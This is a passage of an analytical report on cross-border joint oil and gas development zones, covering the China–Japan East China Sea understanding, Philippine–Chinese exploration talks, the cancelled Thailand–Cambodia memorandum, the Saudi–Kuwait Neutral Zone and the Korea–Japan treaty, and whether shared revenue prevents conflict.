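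The second understanding dealt with Chunxiao, a field outside the joint zone. Chinese enterprises would welcome Japanese companies as participants in the field, in accordance with Chinese law on foreign investment in offshore oil and gas. Japan's title for the understanding referred to the development of the field, using its Japanese name, Shirakaba. The longer title printed by China Daily (2008) specifies the participation of a Japanese "legal person" in accordance with Chinese laws.

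Japan maintained that Chunxiao was now subject to joint development. China's vice foreign minister, Wu Dawei, called it "cooperative development", which meant that Japanese firms could invest in a Chinese field much as other foreigners could. The wording fits the Chinese reading better, because even in Japan's version the companies would work under Chinese law. Japan could reply that ordinary foreign investment would not need an exchange of notes between governments. In a joint press statement the same day, the two governments also described the cooperation as without prejudice to either country's legal position.

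Both governments told their publics that they had conceded nothing. Japan's foreign minister said the agreement did not harm either side's legal stance, Reuters reported. A Chinese spokeswoman had said the day before that it did not compromise China's claims in the East China Sea or to Chunxiao. The vague wording let both governments announce a deal, but neither could implement it without giving up its own interpretation.

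The understanding also faced opposition in China. Nguyen Dang cites Zhang Xinjun, a legal scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who says that during the negotiations China had wanted joint development around the Senkakus in return for compromising elsewhere. Japan did not agree, which in Zhang's view made it politically impossible for the Chinese government to go further. If so, a larger share of the gas would probably not have solved the problem, because China wanted a concession on the islands.

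### Drilling on the Chinese side

The governments held their first talks on implementation in July 2010. China cancelled the second round that September after a boat collision near the Senkakus. China's foreign ministry blames the breakdown on incidents caused by Japan and on Japan's "misinterpretation" of the 2008 consensus. Relations worsened again in 2012, when Japan nationalized three of the five islands.

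China meanwhile developed the gas on its own. An executive of its state-owned offshore oil company confirmed in 2010 that the Chunxiao gas field was producing. Between 2013 and 2015, China built a dozen platforms near the median line. Japan counted 16 Chinese structures in the area in 2016, according to The Japan Times' *Japan protests China's continued gas development* (2016). By April 2026 the number had reached 23, according to Daily Excelsior's *Japan protests China’s new structure in East China Sea amid rising tensions*.

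Japan protested against new structures in January, April and July 2026. In July, it again urged China to resume talks on the 2008 agreement, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New Movement by China Concerning Unilateral Development of Natural Resources* (2026). Adnkronos' *Japan Protests Chinese Gas Drilling in East China Sea* (2026) reports that Japan also protested in June after finding a mobile drilling vessel on the Chinese side. Vessel-tracking data in AMTI's *Delving Deeper* suggest that China may be planning to move into waters even more sensitive for Japan.

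A revival looks unlikely while wider relations are so poor. Ties deteriorated in 2025 after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Japonia* (2026). Japan also has security concerns about the platforms. Its defence minister suggested in 2015 that China could put radar on them, according to AMTI's *Platforms of Mistrust*.

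The recognition problem helps explain why the two governments read the 2008 text so differently, but it may not be the main reason the zone failed. China can produce gas without Japan. Implementing the agreement would force it to share some of that gas and weaken its argument that the western side is undisputed. Japan has little to offer in return except access to the waters around the Senkakus, and granting that would undermine its position that the islands are not in dispute.

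Meierding found no further militarized incidents around the gas fields between the 2008 agreement and 2017. The agreement produced no shared income, so shared income cannot explain the calm. The agreement may have discouraged confrontations in some other way, but Japan's decision not to drill could also account for their absence.

### A seismic survey that became unconstitutional

In the South China Sea, an agreement that involved no drilling raised the same question of whether cooperating meant recognising a rival's claim. In September 2004 the Chinese and Philippine national oil companies agreed to a joint seismic survey. Vietnam's national oil company joined in 2005, and the project became the Joint Marine Seismic Undertaking. It covered about 143,000 square kilometres, almost 20 times the area of the Malaysia–Thailand zone, and included Reed Bank, a gas prospect in the Philippines' exclusive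 economic zone.

The companies would share data but had no right to drill or produce oil. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo presented the project as "just a research survey" that did not affect any party's legal position. This was a reasonable view under the law of the sea, since the parties were not drilling or dividing any resources.

Surveying went smoothly at first, but many Filipinos objected to working with China in their country's own waters. The agreement expired in 2008 amid allegations of corruption and of selling out national sovereignty, and the parties did not renew it.

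In January 2023 the Philippine Supreme Court declared the undertaking unconstitutional. The country's 1987 constitution requires the state to keep full control and supervision over the exploration of natural resources. According to Syailendra, the court held that even "pre-exploration" surveying counted as exploration, and that joint ownership of the data deprived the state of the required control.

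A without-prejudice clause does not answer this objection, because the court was concerned with who controlled the work. A joint authority like the one in the Malaysia–Thailand zone would probably fail the same test, because each country's co-chairman can veto decisions.

### The Philippines and China from 2018 to 2026

President Rodrigo Duterte, who took office in 2016, sought better relations with China and played down the tribunal's ruling. Even so, he said in 2017 that Xi had threatened war if the Philippines drilled for oil in the South China Sea. In November 2018, during Xi's visit to Manila, the two governments signed a memorandum on oil and gas cooperation that set up a framework for negotiations and left the terms of any joint project for later. A joint steering committee first met in October 2019, and a year later Duterte lifted a moratorium on exploration in place since 2015.

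*It Takes Two to Tango* (2026), a commentary published by the Singapore research school RSIS, says that Duterte and Xi had agreed to give the Philippines 60 per cent of the revenue and China 40 per cent. Even if they had, the generous split did not save the talks, which Duterte ended in June 2022, at the end of his term. His foreign secretary, Teodoro Locsin, said the talks had gone as far as the Philippine constitution allowed and that the country would not give up sovereignty to develop its resources.

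His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, agreed with Xi in January 2023 to restart talks. The Supreme Court ruled on the seismic survey the same month, and the talks made no visible progress for three years.

In 2026, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz led the Philippines, which imports almost all its oil from the Gulf, to declare a national energy emergency. In late March, Marcos said that the war in the Middle East might give new impetus to joint exploration (Cabato, 2026, *Marcos open to reviving stalled PH-China oil, gas talks*). The Chinese embassy replied that China was open to dialogue as long as the Philippines showed "sincerity" (BusinessWorld, *China signals openness to talks on joint oil exploration with Philippines*). Officials met in Quanzhou, China, on 28 March and held what the Philippine foreign ministry called initial exchanges on oil and gas.

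By August, Marcos was more optimistic. He told foreign journalists that he saw a "distinct possibility" of joint exploration and that the two sides were working on terms of reference, according to Interaksyon's *Marcos says joint oil and gas exploration with China a 'distinct possibility'* (2026). Hiru News reported that he gave no timetable when asked whether the two sides could conclude a deal before he leaves office in 2028.

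Supporters can argue that the Philippines needs its own gas and cannot easily get it while Chinese ships obstruct exploration. In April 2022, for instance, Chinese coast guard and militia vessels shadowed a Norwegian ship surveying in the Philippine zone. Talks might also calm a tense relationship, which is partly why Chatham House's *Hormuz crisis could lead to constructive dialogue between ASEAN and China* (2026) welcomed them. But the energy crisis is a weak argument for a joint project, because a new offshore field takes years to develop and could not relieve a shortage in 2026.

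The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, has led the opposition within the government. In July he argued that China usually uses joint exploration to get into Philippine waters, and that short-term gains cannot replace the country's long-term interests. In early November he said there was no basis for discussing it. The Chinese embassy responded by recounting China's offers since the 1980s and accused him of obstructing cooperation for personal political gain, according to the Manila newspaper Siong Po. The embassy claimed that without such opponents, Filipinos might already be benefiting from the oil and gas.

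Teodoro's argument is hard to dismiss as a personal view, because a 2024 act on maritime zones wrote the tribunal's ruling into Philippine law. If Marcos negotiated over Reed Bank as a shared area, he would risk reviving China's claim, which the Philippines believes the tribunal extinguished.

China has also attached its own conditions. At Quanzhou, its delegate asked the Philippines for more "concrete steps" to stabilize relations. RSIS links the request to China's anger over American missiles in the northern Philippines and Japanese troops at a military exercise there. Unlike China, the Philippines wants to keep energy separate from such issues.

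Syailendra suggests avoiding the question of sovereignty by making the project an ordinary service contract. Philippine law would apply, and a Chinese company could receive part of the output but no rights over the seabed. The contract would define its area by coordinates and not mention sovereignty. China offered Japan a similar arrangement at Chunxiao, where Chinese law applied. That arrangement suited China, but Japan insisted that it had been promised more. Syailendra accepts that China may well refuse such a contract at Reed Bank, since it would be a foreign investor in waters it considers its own.

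Diplomacy has moved faster on other parts of the dispute than on joint exploration, for which Marcos and the Chinese government have yet to announce terms. On 15 November the Philippine foreign minister announced that ASEAN and China had substantially completed a code of conduct for the South China Sea, according to Interaksyon's *ASEAN, China reach substantial completion of South China Sea code* (2026).

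## Agreements that never produced shared income

China and Japan never turned their 2008 understanding into a treaty. Other pairs of states signed agreements to share oil and gas, some with maps and joint commissions, but never had any to share. O'Brien could confirm that governments had put only 15 of the 27 joint zones into effect. The rest are weak evidence on whether sharing reduces conflict, because the partners never had shared income to lose.

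### What a government gives up by walking out

A signed agreement gives both sides a financial stake once they receive income from it or can confidently expect to. This can take decades, and companies may never find anything worth producing.

Suppose a zone would be worth 100 to a state on the day production started, but production is 15 years away and has only one chance in five of ever happening. If the state discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, the agreement is worth

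100 × 0.2 × 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 9

to it today. Leaving now would cost the state 9, compared with about 100 once gas was flowing. A politician with an election a few months away may not care much even about the 9.

Some agreements last for years without producing income. Malaysia and Thailand earned nothing from their zone for 26 years, and neither tried to leave. Such an agreement can still prevent provocative drilling or give officials a reason to keep meeting. But little protects it if relations worsen, as they did between Thailand and Cambodia.

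### Two areas in one package

Cambodia claimed a continental shelf in the Gulf of Thailand in 1972, and Thailand claimed an overlapping one in 1973. Nguyen and Davenport (2026), in *Overlapping Maritime Claims in the Gulf of Thailand*, trace the overlap partly to disagreements about how much seabed a country can claim around its islands and partly to a 1907 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia.

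The treaty gave Siam the islands down to and including Koh Kut, which lies close to the Cambodian coast. It also started the land border at a point on the shore opposite the island's highest peak. Cambodia's 1972 line runs out to sea across Koh Kut, so on a map it seems to claim half the island. Surakiart Sathirathai, the Thai foreign minister who led the 2001 negotiations, insists that Cambodia has long accepted that Koh Kut is Thai, according to The Nation's *Contentious MOU or sound framework for negotiations?* (2024). The line has still caused trouble in Thai politics.

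On 18 June 2001, Thailand and Cambodia signed a memorandum in Phnom Penh that Thais call MOU 44, after the Buddhist year 2544. Its two pages and map divide the area of their overlapping claims, about 26,000 square kilometres, at the 11th parallel. The two states were to draw a boundary in the northern part, which covers about 10,000 square kilometres and includes the waters around Koh Kut. They were to share the oil and gas in the southern part, which covers about 16,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of the Malaysia–Thailand zone.

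The memorandum treated the boundary and the sharing agreement as an "indivisible package", so the states had to conclude both at the same time. There was a good argument for linking them, because each state could give way on one in return for a gain on the other, as Australia and Timor-Leste later did in their conciliation. Thailand probably cared most about a boundary that would put its ownership of Koh Kut beyond doubt, while Cambodia, the much poorer country, needed the revenue.

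Linking the two negotiations means that a deadlock in either blocks both. If each had an even chance of succeeding and the two were independent, the package would have only a one-in-four chance. Trading concessions can improve those odds, but somebody has to keep both negotiations moving, and the memorandum provided only a joint technical committee of the two governments to do this.

### Why the talks went nowhere

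The governments hardly used the committee. Sato (2026), in *Bridging the Gulf?*, counts five rounds of talks in 25 years. Thailand's foreign minister, Sihasak Phuangketkeow, counts only two official ones. Nguyen and Davenport blame recurring political tension, disagreement about how to extract the resources together, and Thai worries that joint development would weaken Thailand's claims.

Existing licences made an agreement harder, as they had in Thailand's talks with Malaysia. Thailand had granted concessions inside the overlap to several companies, including its national oil company PTTEP, Chevron and a subsidiary of Shell. The talks with Cambodia never got far enough to deal with these companies' rights.

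The overlap's reported oil and gas were valuable enough to make a deal attractive, so a lack of resources was not the obstacle. Press reports put the gas at nearly 12 trillion cubic feet (about 340 billion cubic metres), more than twice what the Malaysia–Thailand zone had produced by 2019. They value the gas and oil together at about US$300 billion. The two treasuries would receive far less, because that figure is the gross value of resources that companies have yet to develop.

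*The 2001 MoU Between Thailand and Cambodia* (Roth, 2024) accepts an earlier description of the memorandum as merely an agreement to agree. The memorandum contained no formula for dividing the income and created no authority to issue licences. Thailand's 1979 memorandum with Malaysia had left much less undecided.

| | Malaysia–Thailand | Thailand–Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum signed | 1979 | 2001 |
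| Area to share | About 7,250 km² | About 16,000 km² |
| Boundary nearer the coast | Agreed beforehand | To be agreed at the same time |
| Division of income | Equal | Left for later talks |
| Joint body | Authority to run the zone | Committee to negotiate |
| Position in late 2026 | Producing, with a contract to 2060 | Memorandum cancelled |

The Malaysian zone had also earned nothing after 25 years, so the lack of income alone does not explain why it lasted and the arrangement between Thailand and Cambodia did not. By then the Malaysian zone had an authority, contracts and gas that companies were about to bring ashore, while Thailand and Cambodia still had only their original two-page agreement.

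### An island and a change of mind

The memorandum was vulnerable to disputes unrelated to gas. In November 2009 the Thai cabinet voted to revoke it after Cambodia appointed Thaksin Shinawatra as an economic adviser. Thaksin was the ousted Thai prime minister whose government had signed the memorandum. Thailand never completed the revocation.

The next big campaign against the memorandum came in 2024, when a government led by the Pheu Thai party announced it would pursue talks on joint drilling. The rival Palang Pracharath party and nationalist activists demanded that the government cancel the memorandum. A Palang Pracharath politician said that the memorandum accepted Cambodia's claim to half of Koh Kut, and that talks based on it would therefore mean a loss of Thai territory.

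The government replied that the memorandum only recorded what each side claimed. Roth finds much of the government's explanation thorough but notes that few people had a chance to read the text. In a poll that November, 59 per cent of respondents said they did not understand the controversy. Of the rest, nearly 63 per cent had little or no trust that the government could protect Thai interests and sovereignty under the memorandum.

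Thailand faced much the same difficulty as China's neighbours. Talks about sharing drew attention to the fact that it had signed a map showing Cambodia's line. The head of the Council of State, which advises the government on law, urged journalists to write "claimed territory" because "overlapping area" might have consequences in international law.

Anutin Charnvirakul, then interior minister, was among those who defended the memorandum in 2024. He said that Koh Kut was Thai, that the memorandum conceded no territory, and that Thailand could not abolish it without Cambodia's consent. He abolished it unilaterally eighteen months later, as prime minister.

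### War on the land border and an election

In between, Thailand and Cambodia fought over their land border, which was covered by a separate memorandum signed in 2000, according to Geopolitical Monitor. A Cambodian soldier died in a skirmish in May 2025. In June, Cambodia's former leader Hun Sen released a recording of a private phone call with the Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, and she lost the premiership over the resulting scandal. Five days of fighting in July killed dozens of people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. A ceasefire broke down, heavy fighting resumed in December, and the two sides agreed to stop again at the end of that month.

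Anutin, who had succeeded Paetongtarn in September, called an election for February 2026. His Bhumjaithai party promised to cancel the maritime memorandum immediately. Prachatai (2026), a Thai news site, reports that many saw this as an appeal to nationalist feeling left over from the clashes. Anutin won the election. Cambodia reaffirmed its commitment to the memorandum in April, but the Thai cabinet approved terminating it on 5 May.

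Anutin denied that the decision had anything to do with the conflict. In the Thai government's *Cabinet Approves Termination of the 2001 MOU between Thailand and Cambodia* (2026), he says that 25 years had brought no progress and that both countries now belonged to UNCLOS and could use it as a guide. The UNCLOS reason was new, since Cambodia had ratified the convention only that year, but the lack of progress had been evident for most of the time the memorandum was in force, including when Anutin was defending it. AsiaOne's *Cambodia and Thailand begin UN-backed conciliation on maritime dispute in Singapore* (2026) describes the termination as fallout from the border clashes, and the timing strongly supports that.

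Cancelling the agreement stopped no payments to the Thai treasury, and no power station depended on gas from the overlap. If the zone had been supplying Thailand, Anutin would have had to explain to voters where the replacement gas would come from. He could still have promised to cancel, but the promise would have been riskier.

### From Singapore to Kuala Lumpur

Cambodia announced on the day of the termination that it would use compulsory conciliation, the procedure Timor-Leste had used against Australia. It filed on 2 June. Thailand agreed to take part but temporarily suspended other two-way talks, including those on the land border, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thailand to join UN maritime arbitration with Cambodia* (2026).

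A week before filing, Cambodia had also withdrawn its exclusion of boundary disputes from binding proceedings. This carried little risk because Thailand has kept the exclusion it made in 2011. Under UNCLOS, that exclusion protects Thailand from binding cases on boundaries but also prevents it from bringing one against Cambodia without Cambodia's agreement.

The commission first met the parties in Singapore from 14 to 16 September 2026. Cambodia's foreign minister, Prak Sokhonn, presented the case as a way to rebuild trust. Sihasak accused Cambodia of hypocrisy and of playing the victim, and brought up the leaked call, rockets that had killed Thai civilians and landmines that had maimed Thai soldiers. *Thailand and Cambodia kick off maritime conciliation in Singapore* (Wong, 2026) also reports his complaint that Cambodia had ignored an offer to hold direct talks for six months and go to conciliation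 together if they failed.

Cambodia and Thailand disagree about what the commission should discuss. Cambodia wants a single boundary for all purposes. If that proves impossible, it would accept joint development and leave the boundary for later. If that also fails, it wants a report with recommendations. Thailand says the proceedings concern only the boundary. Both positions abandon the 2001 package, since neither government now insists on settling the boundary and joint development together.

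The Timor Sea commission set a useful precedent for Cambodia by holding that its mandate included provisional arrangements as well as boundaries, and it ended up dealing with Greater Sunrise. Nguyen and Davenport note that conciliation covers only disputes that arose after UNCLOS came into force in November 1994, and the two shelf claims are about two decades older than that. But Cambodia could argue that a dispute over provisional arrangements began when Thailand ended the memorandum, which would help bring resource sharing within a commission's mandate.

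The mood improved after the Singapore meeting. At a second meeting in The Hague in October, the two governments agreed on confidence-building measures, although the commission observed that they had not fully carried out earlier agreements, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, Thailand Agree on Confidence-Building Measures at Second UNCLOS Conciliation Meeting* (2026). At the third meeting, which ended in Kuala Lumpur on 27 November, the parties set up a joint group of experts on technical boundary questions and agreed to let the commission visit the relevant islands, according to Xinhua's *Cambodia, Thailand agree to UN commission site visit in maritime boundary talks* (2026). Prak called this a step forward, and Sihasak hoped for continued progress.

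So far the announced work is about drawing a maritime boundary, which is what Thailand wanted. The talks have advanced while the land border remains tense. Governments that were recently at war can evidently negotiate over the sea without a joint zone, and perhaps more easily with a neutral commission taking part.

### Whether shared gas could have prevented the fighting

Thailand's joint zone with Malaysia paid each government an average of about US$330 million a year up to 2019. If Thailand and Cambodia had followed that example and were sharing gas by 2025, the same income would have equalled a little under 1 per cent of Cambodia's annual economic output. It would have mattered much less to Thailand, whose economy is more than ten times as large. The area that Thailand and Cambodia both claim is larger and might have paid more, but Cambodia would still have had far more to lose than its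 stronger neighbour.

Thailand and Cambodia already had a bigger economic relationship than a joint zone would have created. Their trade was worth several billion dollars a year, and hundreds of thousands of Cambodians worked in Thailand and sent money home. Trade figures overstate what a country loses when trade stops, because it can buy and sell elsewhere. Even so, the likely losses were at least comparable to a year's income from a zone, and the prospect of them did not prevent the fighting.

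In June 2025, before the main clashes, Thailand closed border crossings and Cambodia stopped buying Thai fuel. Gartzke and colleagues see cutting economic ties as a substitute for force, but here both governments cut profitable ties and then fought anyway. If they had been running a joint zone, they might have suspended that too.

The war also had causes that a gas treaty could not have addressed. Soldiers faced each other along an unsettled frontier with ancient temples that both nations care about, and leaders on both sides gained politically at home by looking firm. A joint zone could have removed disputes over drilling, but the fighting did not start over them. Gas income could have restrained either army only if its government had weighed that income against national territory during a crisis and then persuaded commanders on the border to hold back.

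A working zone might still have helped limit the conflict, though the Malaysian case offers little evidence for this because Thailand and Malaysia had no comparable dispute over their land border. Officials from both sides would have met regularly for decades, and some of them might have helped contain the first skirmish. The zone would also have given business and energy ministries in both capitals a reason to argue for restraint. If Cambodia had been able to count on its own gas revenue, it might have behaved differently long before 2025.

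More realistically, Thailand and Cambodia might have kept sharing gas from the zone while they fought on land. Closing the wells and pipelines once they existed would have cost both governments revenue, and neither army needed to attack them to win ground near a temple. Continued production would have benefited the companies and both finance ministries, but it would not have shown that sharing prevents conflict.

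### A joint area beside British licences near the Falklands

Argentina and the United Kingdom both claim the Falkland Islands, which Argentina calls the Malvinas, and they fought a war over them after Argentina invaded in 1982. On 27 September 1995, when relations were much better, they signed a joint declaration on offshore oil and gas in the South West Atlantic. It created a special area of cooperation south-west of the islands and a joint commission to prepare the area for licensing. A sovereignty formula protected both sides' claims.

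From the first day, Britain held that the Falklands could license exploration outside the special area, and Argentina rejected that right. The islands opened a licensing round within weeks. In 1998 companies drilled six wells north of the islands under these licences and found traces of oil, but nothing they could sell at a profit.

Under the arrangement, Argentina was to share the special area, whose value was uncertain, while the Falklands licensed the waters that most interested the companies. If Argentina kept cooperating, it risked seeming to accept the British licences. Britain could answer that the declaration had never included a moratorium elsewhere. The two sides could not agree on how to license the special area, and the commission's work stopped in 2000.

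Argentina withdrew from the declaration in March 2007, days before the 25th anniversary of the invasion. President Néstor Kirchner's government said Britain had used the declaration to justify acting alone. Like Thailand in 2026, Argentina gave up no revenue by leaving, and its government could present the withdrawal as a defence of national territory.

Three years later the British company Rockhopper discovered the Sea Lion oilfield, north of the islands and well outside the special area. Argentina responded by restricting shipping and penalising companies that took part in the drilling. In December 2025 Rockhopper and the project's lead company, Navitas of Israel, made the final decision to invest in Sea Lion, and they plan to produce the first oil in 2028. Argentina condemned the decision. If the project goes to plan, the first oil income from these waters will go to the Falklands and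 the companies, with no share for Argentina.

Neither the declaration nor its collapse had much visible effect on the risk of war. Britain has kept a strong garrison on the islands since 1982, and Argentine governments have pursued their claim peacefully since the return of democracy. The declaration came out of the friendlier diplomacy of the 1990s and ended when that diplomacy did. This fits Meierding's view that good relations have to come first, but because the declaration produced no income, its failure is not evidence against the idea that shared income could have helped.

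### A memorandum that ended in court

Equatorial Guinea and Gabon dispute part of their land border, the sea off their coasts and three tiny islands. Gabonese forces took the largest island, Mbanié, in 1972. The islands have little value of their own, but they lie in waters where both countries hope to find oil. In July 2004, the two governments signed a UN-mediated memorandum providing for joint exploration in the disputed area, but they never set up a working zone.

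In 2016 Gabon and Equatorial Guinea agreed to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and the case reached the Court in 2021. Gabon claimed the islands under a document it called the Bata Convention, which it said the two presidents had signed in 1974. On 19 May 2025 the Court ruled that this document was not a treaty with legal force. It upheld the title to all three islands that Equatorial Guinea had inherited from Spain.

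The governments had asked the Court only which legal titles counted, so they still have to negotiate the sea boundary. The ruling makes an equal joint zone less likely, because Equatorial Guinea can now bargain from a stronger position. The case also shows that a failed sharing agreement need not lead to violence. The two states kept the dispute peaceful for two decades without any shared income, and then took it to court.

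### Half the oil and an Iranian garrison on Abu Musa

The 1971 agreement between Iran and Sharjah produced shared income, although two datasets code it as a failure because Iran landed troops at once.

Abu Musa is a small island in the Persian Gulf, on the approach to the Strait of Hormuz. Sharjah, then a separate emirate under British protection, governed it, and Iran claimed it. Britain was about to leave the Gulf, and Sharjah could not stop Iran alone. In November 1971, with British mediation, the two sides signed a memorandum under which neither gave up its claim or recognized the other's. Iranian troops would occupy an agreed part of the island, and Sharjah would keep jurisdiction over the rest. The American company Buttes Gas and Oil would go on exploring offshore under its licence from Sharjah, and Iran and Sharjah would split the government revenue equally. Iran also promised Sharjah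 financial aid until its oil income grew.

Iranian forces landed on Abu Musa on 30 November, two days before Sharjah joined the new United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a member of Sharjah's ruling family met them as they arrived. The same day, Iran seized the nearby Tunb islands from the emirate of Ras al-Khaimah, which had refused to sign any agreement, and people died in the fighting there. The landing on Abu Musa was therefore part of the agreement and not a breach of it, although the UAE has long argued that Sharjah signed under duress. Coding Abu Musa as a failed joint zone mistakes the pressure Iran used to get the agreement for the agreement's collapse.

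Buttes found oil at the Mubarak field, near the island, in 1972. Production began in 1974 and brought in income within three years of the signing. Iran and Sharjah shared the revenue for years, through the Iranian revolution of 1979 and most of the Iran–Iraq war, though it is less clear how regularly the payments reached Iran, and until when.

The money did not settle the wider dispute. On 18 April 1988, during a day of battle with the United States Navy, Iranian speedboats attacked vessels at the Mubarak field. Iran was willing to endanger the field despite its half share, which was tiny compared with its own oil exports. The potential loss could not have mattered much next to its conflict with the United States. In 1992 Iran tightened its control of Abu Musa and turned away people arriving on a boat from Sharjah. The UAE complained to the United Nations, and it still claims all three islands.

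Sharjah could not have won a fight with Iran, and it depended on the oil far more than Iran did, so the income gave it a reason to tolerate the arrangement. Responsibility for defence and foreign policy had passed to the UAE, most of whose oil wealth belongs to Abu Dhabi. The federal government would therefore have decided whether to go to war, while the lost revenue would have been Sharjah's.

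## Vetoes, end dates and excluded claimants

Shared ownership can create disputes, even between friendly governments. If production needs both owners' consent, either can withhold it to get its way on something else. A government that expects better terms after the treaty ends may prefer to leave the oil in the ground until then. A neighbour with a claim to the same seabed may face two owners instead of one.

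### Two allies that shut their own oilfields

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have shared a stretch of desert since 1922, when they agreed to leave the land between them undivided. In 1965 they split it in two, with each governing one half, but kept equal ownership of the oil in both. They also share the seabed off the coast. The area, still widely called the Neutral Zone, has two main oilfields. Companies owned by the two states jointly run Khafji, the offshore field. At Wafra, the onshore field, Kuwait's state company works with the American company Chevron, which holds the Saudi half of the rights.

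The owners, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, are close allies. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Kuwaiti government took refuge in Saudi Arabia, and the coalition that drove the Iraqis out was based there. Yet the two governments left both fields idle for about five years.

Khafji closed in October 2014, when it was producing about 280,000 barrels a day. The Saudi side said the field broke new rules on air pollution. Wafra, which produced about 200,000 barrels a day, closed in May 2015. Chevron said it could not get work permits and equipment through the Kuwaiti authorities. Together the fields had supplied about half a per cent of the world's oil.

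Pollution and permits were probably not the only causes of the dispute. In 2008 Saudi Arabia had extended Chevron's rights for 30 years, and Kuwait complained that nobody had consulted it. Kuwait also wanted to build a large new refinery on coastal land that Chevron was using at Al-Zour. In 2015 Kuwait's oil minister wrote to his Saudi counterpart that the closure of Khafji breached the 1965 agreement and that Saudi Arabia would be liable for the losses.

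Half a century after agreeing to share the oil, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were again arguing over whether to settle a question of sovereignty before resuming production. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told Bloomberg in October 2018 that Kuwait wanted to settle it first, while he wanted to restart the fields and keep talking.

Kuwait and Saudi Arabia settled on 24 December 2019 with a supplement to their boundary agreements and a memorandum on restarting the fields. Chevron reportedly received five years to move out of Al-Zour. Khafji resumed production in February 2020 and Wafra that July. At their earlier rates, the two fields would have produced roughly 900 million barrels during the closure, worth about US$45 billion at US$50 a barrel. The oil was still in the ground, so the owners had postponed most of this income rather than lost it.

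The delay was also easier to bear than these figures suggest. Each country's half came to about 240,000 barrels a day, less than a tenth of Kuwait's output and between 2 and 3 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia had enough spare capacity elsewhere to replace its share several times over. A partner knows that an owner in that position can hold out for a long time.

When neither owner can run the field alone, the weaker partner's share is protected, but each owner also has a veto and can close the field. The closures also fit the idea that states can show resolve by interrupting a profitable relationship instead of using force. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pursued their quarrel through pollution rules and work permits, though they were very unlikely to have fought over it in any case.

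In *Why Joint Development Agreements Fail*, Xue (2019) mentions the argument that a shared Arab identity helped this zone succeed, but warns that writers who credit "shared values" rarely explain how they help. The closures also cast doubt on the argument. Rivals would have more reasons to use a veto than Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had, and less goodwill to help them end the deadlock.

### What deadlock rules can force a government to do

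The 1965 agreement provided for disputes by setting up a permanent committee, with equal numbers from each side, that could make recommendations to ministers. If friendly methods failed, including an appeal to the Arab League, the dispute was to go to the International Court of Justice. Neither government took the closures to the Court, and political bargaining reopened the fields. A lawsuit would have embarrassed two allied monarchies, and a favourable ruling would not by itself have produced work permits.

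In January 1974, Japan and South Korea signed a treaty with more detailed rules for their joint zone in the East China Sea. The zone's coordinates enclose roughly 82,000 square kilometres, more than eleven times the area of the Malaysia–Thailand zone, although the South China Morning Post gives the area as 44,618. The treaty divides the zone into subzones. Each government licenses a company in every subzone, and the two companies share costs and output equally.

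The Centre for International Law's *Agreement between Japan and the Republic of Korea Concerning Joint Development* (1974), an unofficial copy of the treaty, contains several ways out of a deadlock:

| Problem | Solution in the treaty |
|---|---|
| The companies cannot agree on which of them will run operations | The governments consult for two months, after which the companies draw lots |
| A government does not respond to the companies' operating agreement | Approval is automatic after two months |
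| The companies cannot agree on which area to give back | They give back any area that both proposed and half of what each proposed separately |
| One company leaves | The other can continue alone until a replacement arrives, if the departing company's government approves |
| The governments disagree about the treaty | Three arbitrators make a binding decision |

Powell suggested drawing lots for things that states cannot divide. This is practical here because the company that loses the draw gives up only control of operations and still gets half the oil.

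Most of these rules are useless until both governments have licensed a company. Each government must do so within three months of the treaty taking effect, and must replace a company that leaves "as soon as possible". The treaty provides no remedy if a government names nobody. A joint commission with two members from each country can discuss the problem, but it can only make recommendations, and both sides must agree to them.

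The treaty's arbitration procedure also has a gap. Each government appoints one arbitrator, and the president of the International Court of Justice can choose the third if necessary, but the treaty does not let anyone appoint an arbitrator for a government that refuses to name its own. In 1950 the Court considered similar clauses in the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and advised that the United Nations secretary-general could not appoint the third member of a commission when one side had refused to choose its own member. Japan might well take part in an arbitration, but South Korea is not known to have asked for one.

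### Why Japan may prefer to wait

South Korea and Japan explored the zone together in the 1980s and drilled seven wells without finding a field worth developing. According to The Korea Times (2024), Japan's reluctance has held up progress since the 1990s. In 2020 South Korea licensed its national oil company to explore again and asked Japan to name a partner, but Japan did not.

Japan has pointed to the poor prospects, and seven disappointing wells support that explanation. Many South Koreans suspect that Japan is waiting for the treaty to end because the law of the sea has moved in Japan's favour since 1974.

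The legal scholar Shim Sangmin describes the change in *Continental shelf agreement emerges as a new variable in Korea-Japan relations* (JoongAng Ilbo, May 2025). South Korea had used natural prolongation to claim the seabed almost as far as the Okinawa Trough, close to Japan. Japan objected, but it risked losing the whole area under that principle, so half the oil was a reasonable compromise. Courts now start with the median line, which leaves most of the zone on Japan's side, so half is much less attractive to Japan.

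An invented example shows when waiting pays. Suppose the zone's gas is worth 100 whenever production starts. Japan gets 50 under the treaty, but would get 90 if the treaty ended and the two states then agreed on a median-line boundary. If Japan discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, waiting n years is worth

90 × 0.95ⁿ

to it today. This is more than 50 once the end is 11 years away or less. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, waiting pays as much as 29 years ahead, which for a treaty ending in 2028 means from 1999.

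The example assumes that a boundary would follow at once. If agreeing on one took another ten years, a government using the 5 per cent rate would gain from waiting only in the treaty's last year. The prospect of a better boundary therefore does not fully explain Japan's reluctance in the 1990s, unless its government was very patient. The failed wells are part of the explanation, because a government loses little by delaying when there may be nothing to produce.

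### A treaty that does not expire by itself

The Korea-Japan treaty took effect on 22 June 1978 and continues after its first 50 years until one government ends it with three years' written notice. A government that wanted to leave in June 2028 therefore had to give notice by 22 June 2025. Press reports often say, incorrectly, that the treaty expires in June 2028. Seo (2024), in *Experts urge talks as Korea-Japan development pact for East China Sea*, reported calls for a new deal within a year to avoid a chaotic "no deal" outcome.

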